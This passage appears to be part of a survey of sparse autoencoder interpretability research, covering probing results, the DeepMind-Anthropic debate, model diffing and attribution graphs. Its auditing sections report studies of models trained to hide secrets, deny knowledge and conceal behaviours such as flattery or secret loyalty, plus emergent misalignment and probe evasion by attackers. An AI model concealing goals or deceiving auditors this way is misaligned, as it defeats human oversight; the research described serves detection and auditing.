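SAEs did help both groups to find faults in their datasets. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one of the best responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They also found other differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A probe could have scored very well on the training data by learning that questions are harmless. Such a probe would have failed on a harmful request phrased as a question, but held-out prompts from the same two sources would not have exposed the mistake.

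They removed these cues before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Without the cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the OOD data. Its near-perfect score therefore depended partly on the SAEs it outperformed, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. They thought they might have found the cues by other means given more time, but they weren't sure they would have noticed them using linear probes alone, without reading through the data by hand.

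Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in established datasets. In CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent fired on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where its output differed from the label were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, the majority classification differed from the label in 25% of cases. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. This is perhaps the best result for SAEs in the paper. In another dataset, which asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, a latent that responds mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

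At first the researchers thought that only SAEs could have revealed these faults. Nanda then suggested running a linear probe over unrelated text and looking at the tokens where it scored highest. The probe trained to spot ChatGPT's writing scored highest on punctuation, which revealed the same cue. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this, because labels for the latents were already online. They also expected the simpler method to miss the second or third most important cue, since a linear probe combines everything it has learned into one direction, while an SAE lists the cues separately.

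A latent for question marks can be a useful lead even if it isn't one of the model's true features, because researchers can find out whether the cue is real by reading the data. Smith and colleagues noted that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under study. Someone could use SAEs for a small open model to check a dataset before training a larger model on it. They said SAEs were helping them investigate datasets as much as models.

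### Why the sparse probes may have failed

Smith and colleagues sorted what a probe can learn into three kinds of pattern. Noise is peculiar to the training examples. Spurious correlations hold for all data of the familiar kind but fail elsewhere, and the true signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did nearly perfectly on held-out familiar data, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations, or captured less of the true signal. The authors offered four possible reasons:

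- "Harmful intent", as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then have no small set of latents that picks it out.
- It may be such a combination, but the SAE may not have learned the basic concepts cleanly.
- The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions altogether, so that a probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
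- The SAE may represent spurious correlations just as well as the true signal, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

A hypothetical example shows how the lack of a simple concept could produce their results. Suppose an SAE has no latent for harmful intent but has 40 latents for particular kinds of harm, such as fraud or poisoning, and the probe's training data cover only 20 of them. A probe using those 20 latents could classify the familiar data perfectly but miss the other kinds of harm in the OOD set. A linear probe would do better if the 40 latents' directions shared a component, because it could learn that component from the first 20.

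The authors guessed that several of the reasons applied. Unclean or missing concepts would be faults of present SAEs, which better training might fix. The lack of any simple combination would be a more fundamental problem, because people want to detect harmful intent whether or not the model treats it as a basic concept. The authors also considered that harmful intent might be vague and depend on the labelers' values, but then the linear probe's success would be surprising. Pruning could in principle remove spurious latents, though the authors had in effect already done this by cleaning the data. The living-room latent looks like an unclean concept, and the worse result with the reconstruction suggests that missing or distorted information also played a part, but the experiment can't separate the four reasons.

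In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were also no longer sure that a perfect SAE would have any advantage on unfamiliar data. Their prediction may have failed partly because they were wrong to expect a few readable concepts to generalize better, which makes the result weaker evidence about SAEs in particular. The result is still evidence against using current SAEs for this task.

### What the team decided

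The post's summary says the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and exploring other directions, though SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit". The authors did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, but they did not expect SAEs to be a game-changer for interpretability and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. They argued that the large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability.

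They were similarly pessimistic about techniques built on SAEs, and named transcoders as an example. They thought these techniques were unlikely to be a game-changer "any time soon" and "plausibly never will be". Anthropic's attribution graphs, published the next day, rely on transcoders.

The authors gave other reasons for the decision besides the probing experiment. They called its results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own", and Nanda repeated the point in an exchange on X that Marks copied under the post. The authors also cited the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, work by Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and AxBench's steering results. Apollo Research had also found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The few cases where SAEs beat proper baselines seemed to come mostly from niche or contrived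 settings. The authors thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods, though any one failure might mean only that the task didn't suit SAEs. They also pointed to known faults in SAEs, such as feature absorption.

The DeepMind researchers said they might return to SAE research if an important and tractable direction appeared or someone made real progress on the core problems. In the meantime, they planned to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. They recommended that people who continued with SAEs spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practice. They cited Matryoshka SAEs, a new design that seemed to reduce feature absorption, as a hopeful sign.

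### Probes after the decision

Later experiments have mostly agreed that SAE probes rarely beat the best alternatives. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that max-pooled SAE probes on GPT-4o generally did better than linear probes that read the last token, in tests for harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. When they changed the language or format of the test data, the SAE probes generalized worse than the linear ones in two of four cases. They described their findings as broadly consistent with the earlier ones, though more favourable to SAEs. But their baselines did not include the attention probe that had removed much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage in experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which tested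 whether probes can detect if a question is answerable, reports that linear probes beat SAE latents on familiar data, with mixed results on other datasets.

The clearest exception comes from the company Goodfire. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the probes only on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones. SAE probes generalized better to the real messages than attention probes and classifiers trained on the raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed them. This is the kind of advantage that Smith and colleagues had looked for. The researchers suggest several reasons why their result differs from earlier work: their shift from training to test data may have been larger, their SAE had fewer latents for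 its size, their probes classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. However, Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task did at least as well as the SAE probes.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They argue that the positive and negative results on classification need not conflict, because some of the positive results come from comparing SAEs only with baselines that read the last token. They don't attribute the whole disagreement to baselines, since the studies also differ in their models, data and ways of choosing latents.

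Smith and colleagues had also concluded that linear probes were good and cheap enough to monitor commercial models for unsafe behaviour. In January 2026 several of the same researchers reported on such monitoring in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Their work informed Google's use of probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes judged requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

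However, the probes did not generalize as easily as they had in 2025. Those trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a small part of the text. To fix this, the researchers needed new probe designs and more varied training data. One of the new designs extends the attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues had built as a baseline for SAEs. Even with these changes, attackers who adapted to the probes could get past them.

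## What the negative results show: the argument on X and LessWrong

In the argument that followed the DeepMind post, people disagreed about whether SAEs had failed, whether interpretability was the wrong way to do this particular task, or whether the problem was only the choice of task. Nobody disputed the post's numbers. The main exchange took place on X, and Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had helped develop sparse feature circuits, copied it into the comments under the post on LessWrong.

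### The exchange

Tom McGrath of Goodfire said the decision confused him. He prefers the term "interpreter models" to SAEs because he cares about the goal rather than one method of reaching it. Such models excited him because they learn without labels, and he called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new".

Neel Nanda answered that the early hopes for SAEs had combined several claims. SAEs were supposed to reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent each concept crisply and, ideally, break a model's activations down completely. He still found the first claim promising, but thought it much weaker on its own. The probing experiment tested the other two, because he thought a complete and crisp decomposition should have produced better probes.

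Marks replied that the experiment didn't test those claims. He thought that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not give probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. He was glad that researchers were trying interpretability on practical tasks, and partly credited Nanda for this, but thought they had chosen tasks where it was unlikely to help.

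Nanda answered that, as the post had said, his view rested on many disappointments taken together, and that the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He was also bothered by the size of the gap. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come a close second, but a clear gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was bad. His team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

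Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the post, had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and was mostly working on other things. He thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment in them. His assessment included the attribution-graph work Anthropic had just published, which he called exciting, but he saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would contribute something to safety that other methods could not.

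A longer reply under the post, apparently from another co-author, compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. Both can quickly give a first impression of what is in a model or dataset, but they can also leave things out or draw the boundaries between concepts in odd places, which someone then has to correct by hand. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better. The writer liked SAEs as a source of hypotheses but did not know whether they were better for this than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

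### Marks's argument, premise by premise

Marks's objection can be set out as four premises:

1. The experiment limited a probe to a few latents and measured how well it generalized.
2. A probe of this kind might not generalize much better than a linear probe even if the SAE were perfect.
3. So the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs.
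4. There was never a strong reason to expect this to be true.

He concluded that the result shows a limit of interpretability on this task, and that presenting it as a limit of SAEs is a mistake.

A little algebra supports the second premise. Ignoring offsets, a perfect SAE writes each activation as a sum of its latents' directions, $x = \sum_i h_i d_i$. A linear probe with weights *v* then gives the score

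$$v \cdot x = \sum_i h_i\,(v \cdot d_i),$$

which is already a weighted sum of all the perfect latents. A sparse probe is also a weighted sum of latents, with all but a few of the weights set to zero. It can set the remaining weights more freely, since overlapping directions tie the linear probe's weights together. Apart from this, it can do better only if the latents it drops were misleading the linear probe. The DeepMind researchers had removed the misleading cues they knew of from the training data, so there may have been little left for sparsity to fix.

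A real SAE also discards information. A commenter under the post pointed out that the latents therefore contain strictly less information than the activations, so an SAE probe is at a disadvantage. The commenter also said that SAEs are "basically linear", so an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can. This is slightly overstated, because a latent can ignore activity below a threshold, which a linear probe can't do. But no probe can recover the information the SAE has discarded, so SAE probes could outperform linear probes only if relying on a few concepts helped enough to make up for the loss.

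Marks's first premise also leaves out a second comparison in the experiment. Smith and colleagues trained another probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which did not limit it to a few latents, and this probe also did worse on unfamiliar data. A perfect SAE would have lost no information in the reconstruction, so this part of the result does count against SAEs in particular. Marks would presumably agree, since he accepted elsewhere in the exchange that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs.

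The third premise depends on whether the probe is meant to detect the model's concept or the benchmarks' concept. The same commenter imagined an SAE that correctly found the model's own concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. This latent would be exactly what an interpretability researcher wants, but there would be no reason to expect a probe built on it to generalize better to the benchmarks' concept. As a fairer test, the commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

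On the fourth premise, the DeepMind researchers had found the case for sparse probes convincing beforehand and were less sure of it afterwards. Marks did think one related test would be fair, in which people read the labels and decide which latents a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model choose latents in roughly this way. The probes improved only a little, but the test covered just three datasets.

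Marks's conclusion also depends on not counting linear probes as interpretability. He argued that a probe doesn't count if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it has learned. Someone who does count probes would say that one interpretability tool beat another, which makes the result look worse for SAEs and better for the field.

So Marks seems right that the failure of sparse probes is weak evidence about how well SAEs decompose activations. Nanda's practical point doesn't depend on this. He argued that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one. A team deciding what to work on can take the SAE probes' failure into account without knowing its cause.

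### What to conclude from a strong baseline

In several cases, researchers thought SAEs were the best method for a task and then found a simple alternative that did well. Marks argued that people could draw either of two conclusions from this. The first is that the task was easier than it looked, so success at it is weaker evidence in favour of SAEs. The second is that looking inside a model beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people thought, so interpretability as a whole matters less. He gave three examples.

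The first came from an auditing game that Marks and others had run, in which auditors investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good way to look for clues in the training data. Marks's conclusion was almost entirely about interpretability as a whole, because people could understand the training data better than expected without it.

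The second was Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that linear probes could expose the same misleading cues in datasets that SAEs could. Here someone does examine what the probe has learned, so Marks thought this use of probes was arguably an interpretability method. The finding mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another method in the field.

The third concerned a dataset called Bias in Bios, where a classifier has to infer people's professions from their biographies but can learn to rely on gender instead. Marks and colleagues had used a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks at the latents the classifier uses, reads their labels, and removes the latents related to gender. Later, someone showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks took this to mean that the task had been too easy, and he became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks.

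Marks still accepted the reasoning behind SHIFT. In this task the researcher knows that gender is the problem but has no labelled data that separate gender from profession, and so can't train an ordinary probe to find the gender direction. Marks thought most of the value of interpretability lay in situations like this, and only about 35% in finding problems that nobody had anticipated. His more ambitious example was a model that might be reporting either what it believes or what it thinks a human believes. If the two always agree in the available data, labels can't separate them. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often, because a developer willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put that effort into collecting better data.

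Marks and Nanda had also started with different hopes. Marks had long thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, a vague, approximate version should already be useful. He was happy to call SAEs fancy clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms. He conceded that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had more reason to be disappointed.

### Known and unknown concepts

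Nanda had remarked that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery, and he leaned towards thinking that discovery should be the field's central focus. In June 2025, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) used a similar observation to give a general explanation of the conflicting results. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept at the start and the method has to act on it, whereas in discovery the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the concept is the answer. "Surprise" is a familiar idea, but it counts as unknown here if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

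Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage in finding unknown concepts because they supply a long but searchable list of candidates, but are at a disadvantage with known concepts, which many other methods can use directly. Their best argument is that a latent's errors matter when it is used as a detector, but not once it has suggested a hypothesis. Suppose a latent for surprise misses a third of the surprising headlines. A detector built on it will miss them too. A researcher looking for hypotheses needs the latent only to suggest that surprising headlines get more clicks, and can then have people or a language model mark every headline for surprise and check whether the marked ones did. If the latent's label was wrong, the hypothesis will probably fail this check.

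This explains why an SAE may still be a useful source of ideas despite the faults raised earlier in the dispute, such as feature absorption. It doesn't show that SAEs are better at discovery than other methods. Two of Marks's three examples of strong baselines, the semantic search and the probes that expose misleading cues, were used for discovery. His third doesn't fit the division well because the concept was known but the labelled data needed to act on it were missing. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts, and that some people will think the most important problems involve such concepts.

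### Finding patterns in text

One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite comes from their own paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector, rather than on the activations of a language model they wanted to understand. They then selected the few latents that best predicted an outcome, using a regression that gives most latents a weight of zero, and had GPT-4o label each one.

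They also proved a bound on how much a hypothesis can lose between the latent and its label. Let the outcome run from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then

$$S_{\text{label}} \ge S_{\text{latent}} - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(p_{\text{label}},\ p_{\text{latent}})},$$

where precision and recall measure how well the label and the latent pick out the same texts, and the two *p*'s are the shares of texts where the label doesn't apply and where the latent is inactive. Suppose that restaurant reviews on which a latent fires have ratings 0.30 higher than the rest, that precision and recall are both 0.9, and that the label and the latent each pick out a tenth of the reviews. The penalty is then 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the concept in the label must itself be worth at least 0.19. With precision and recall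 of 0.7, the penalty would be 0.33 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Movva and colleagues tested the SAE method on headline clicks, restaurant ratings and the party of speakers in the U.S. Congress. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant predictors. The best of three baselines, which included a standard topic model and methods that ask a language model to propose hypotheses, produced 24. The SAE method was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than the recent language-model methods. This is one of the clearest cases of SAEs outperforming proper competitors, but it concerns text analysis and provides little evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a language model works.

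The same is partly true of a project that Lewis Smith and Nanda supervised after the DeepMind post. A first version appeared on the Alignment Forum in August 2025 as *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (Nick and Lily, 2025), and a fuller one followed as *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fed documents into Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which latents of a Goodfire SAE fired. To compare two models, they gave both the same prompts, ran the answers through Llama and looked for latents that fired on many more answers from one model than from the other. The compared models could be closed, because the method needed only their answers.

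One comparison showed that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. As baselines, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read pairs of answers and propose differences, then summarized or clustered the proposals. A language-model judge checked every proposal against the answers. The SAE's proposals described larger differences on average, and the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens.

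The researchers also hid artificial correlations in a collection of texts, for example by adding Croatian passages full of emojis. The SAE method recovered these correlations, but a language model reading the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on how the researchers had shuffled the texts.

### The retest of model comparison

Nanda and Conmy then took part in a retest of the comparison between models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model baseline, made some changes to the SAE method too, and questioned the measure on which SAEs had won. Suppose a behaviour shows up on a share *f* of prompts, and in a share *a* of those cases the model named in the hypothesis is the one that shows it. The difference between the models is then

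$$f a - f(1 - a) = f(2a - 1).$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as one that appears on every prompt and identifies it 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Kempf and colleagues therefore measured *f* and *a* separately, on prompts that neither method had used to form its hypotheses. They also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract the hypotheses were.

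The SAE method and the language model baseline did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and interest in three comparisons, but the baseline's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, for example, the baseline reported that it used tables to organize information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw the tables. In another comparison, a fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, and only the baseline detected the difference. The SAE method was better at detecting some details, such as an increase in mathematical notation.

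The quality advantage that Jiang and colleagues reported therefore seems to have depended at least partly on the baseline and the measure, as had happened earlier with probes. All five measures in the retest concern quality, so SAEs may still need less compute, especially for comparing many models, since each answer has to go through the reader only once.

In the retest, both methods missed that one of the models had learned to assume its user was a woman. This assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so no method that reads only those answers could have found it. Looking inside a model should help most in such cases, and Kempf and colleagues thought that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption.

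### Auditing models that hide something

That model came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Marks, Nanda and Conmy. They trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it. The secrets were the user's gender, a word the model gave hints about, and an instruction written in code. The researchers then gave a second language model, the auditor, some evidence about the first and asked it to guess the secret.

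For the SAE evidence, they had to pick a few informative latents out of the many that were active. They scored each latent by

$$\text{score} = \bar{a} \times \log\frac{1}{d},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is its average activation at the chosen positions in the prompt and *d* is how often it fires in general. A latent that fires on half of all text gets a factor of log 2, or 0.69, and one that fires on one token in a thousand gets 6.9, so a rare latent can outrank a common one that is several times more active.

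SAE evidence consistently raised the auditor's success above simple baselines, but methods that only manipulate the text worked better. The most effective was to begin the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. In the gender task, Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor that the secret was the user's gender, so it only had to choose between two answers. That is closer to detecting a known concept than to discovering an unknown one.

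Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), again including Marks and Conmy, set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. The researchers did not tell it what kind of behaviour to look for, and it could make ten guesses at the end.

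The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another language model write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text. Some tools that read or alter activations helped on the easier models, but SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts. If so, SAEs should have helped with this task, so the result counts against their view.

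Part of the failure may lie outside the SAE. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which turn up good evidence often don't help the agent, because it uses them too little, can't tell useful evidence from noise or fails to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The SAE tool showed latents from only 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that depends on context. The SAE came from Goodfire, which had removed many harmful features from its published set, according to Jiang and colleagues.

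The successful cases also had a comparison to work from, which the agent in AuditBench did not. Movva and colleagues could compare texts with high and low ratings, and Jiang and colleagues could compare the answers of different models. Each comparison reduced a large number of latents, possibly tens of thousands, to a short list. The agent in AuditBench had only a list of active latents. This difference may explain the negative result. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the best-known use of SAEs in safety research since the DeepMind post, the study of emergent misalignment, which is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

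*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces emergent misalignment in GPT-4o partly to one latent, which it calls the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, this latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a different character. Of all the latents, it was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. The steering result is evidence that the latent matters, whether or not its label is accurate, but it doesn't show that a method needing less compute would have missed the same explanation.

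Researchers were still using this approach in August 2026. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares activations in a way that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the training data. For each subject area, the researchers take the 200 latents whose activity rose most and the 200 whose activity fell most. They then read the labels and choose latents by hand, giving priority to themes that earlier studies had linked to misalignment, such as toxic content, sarcasm and refusal. The comparison can still turn up something unexpected, but the researchers largely know what they are looking for when they make the final selection.

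## How attribution graphs work and how closely the replacement model matches

An SAE can show that a latent for Texas is active while a language model answers a question, but not what made it active or how it affects the answer. On 27 March 2025, the day after the DeepMind post, Anthropic published a method for tracing these causes and effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

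An attribution graph is a diagram of what contributed to one model output on one prompt. Researchers draw it from a replacement model, which has more readable parts than the original, so a graph is only as good as the match between the two.

### A transcoder that spans the layers

An SAE breaks down a model's state at one point. To connect a latent before an MLP layer with a latent after it, a researcher has to follow an effect through the layer's neurons, which is hard because each neuron's response to one input depends on all its other inputs. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can follow the computation through its latents instead of the neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used transcoders to trace computations on single prompts.

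Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the CLT computes

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\big)$$

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer ℓ, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP's true output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The sum means that the reconstruction at layer 10, for example, draws on latents from layers 1 to 10. Training makes this loss small:

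$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

As in an SAE, one term measures the reconstruction error and the other penalizes activity. $\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|$ is the combined length of latent *i*'s decoder vectors, and the constants λ and *c* set the strength and shape of the penalty. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making an already strong latent stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The older SAE penalty kept rising with the latent's strength, which caused shrinkage.

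The largest CLTs had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute because each latent needs separate decoder weights for every layer it can write to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. They add that people can build the same kind of graph from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, or even from neurons.

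### An exact match that proves nothing

Once a CLT is trained, researchers can run the language model with the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, work as before. But errors in earlier reconstructions alter the input to later layers, and the CLT was not trained on such altered input, so the errors can build up.

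To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make a closer copy, the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the numbers by which it divides its activations in normalization steps. They hold both fixed. Then they add a correction to every layer at every token:

$$\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

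Since $\hat{y}^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell$ always equals $y^\ell$, all the activations and the final output now match the original exactly. This match follows from how the correction is defined, so it isn't evidence that anyone understands the model. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 10. If the CLT predicts 7, the correction is 3. If a useless CLT predicts −40, the correction is 50, and the match is still exact. The match would be exact even if the CLT's latents never fired, because the corrections would make up the difference.

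Ameisen and colleagues write that the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, so a reader can see how much of the computation the latents fail to explain.

### From edges to an explanation

Holding attention and normalization fixed makes everything between one latent and the next linear. An attention head that gives a weight of 0.3 to the token "Dallas", for instance, just adds 0.3 times a fixed transformation of that token's activations. The contribution of a source latent *s* to a target latent *t* is then a product:

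$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_\ell\, r_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and $r_t$ is the direction the target reads. $J_\ell$ describes how the fixed attention patterns and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's output at layer ℓ to the target's input. Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and writes at two layers that come before the target's, contributing 0.6 and 0.4 per unit of activation. The edge is then 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2. If the target also receives 1.5 from an input token and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 3, and it activates at 3 if its threshold is below that.

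An attribution graph has nodes for active latents, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They drop the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If *M* is the table of scaled edges, then

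$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500.

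What remains is still hard to read, so people label the latents and group those that play similar roles. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers group the three into a single unit called a supernode.

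The best-known graph shows how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to latents that promote "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues listed the latents that mattered on a similar prompt about Kobe Bryant. An attribution graph also shows how the latents connect.

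The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing latents in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state on this prompt, and it doesn't depend on the exact match between the replacement model and Haiku.

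### What the fidelity figures measure

Ameisen and colleagues published several measures of how closely the substitute resembles the original. The table gives results for their largest CLTs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model gives the same most likely next token (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Normalized reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Normalized reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
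| Completeness of an example graph | 0.80 |
| Replacement score of the same example | 0.61 |
| Correlation between a latent's influence in the graph and its measured effect on later latents | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity of predicted and actual changes, one layer after a perturbation | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure comes from the most demanding test of the CLT's outputs, which allows no corrections, so a single bad layer can ruin the result. The researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to leave out "boring" ones. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, since predictable tokens should be easier to match. But the researchers also left out tokens that the original model got wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether the replacement model makes the same mistakes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez,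 Wu and colleagues (2026), adds that the test used short passages and a fairly small model, and that softer measures, such as KL divergence, might show a different pattern.

The reconstruction errors are averages over layers. The error for Haiku is nearly twice as large as for the 18-layer model, even though Haiku's CLT has three times as many latents and activates more of them per token (about 235, compared with 88). This matters because most of the striking case studies are about Haiku.

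Completeness and the replacement score measure how much of a graph comes from latents rather than errors. *Circuit Tracing* introduced both, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) later applied them to whole conversations. Completeness is the fraction of the nodes' input that comes from latents or input tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that travels from the input tokens entirely through latents.

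A small graph shows the difference. Suppose that the output draws 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that the latent draws half of its input from a token and half from another error node. Only the path from the token through the latent counts towards the replacement score:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Completeness gives partial credit. The output has a weight of 1 and 80% of its input is explained, while the latent has a weight of 0.8 and half of its input is explained:

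$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67$$

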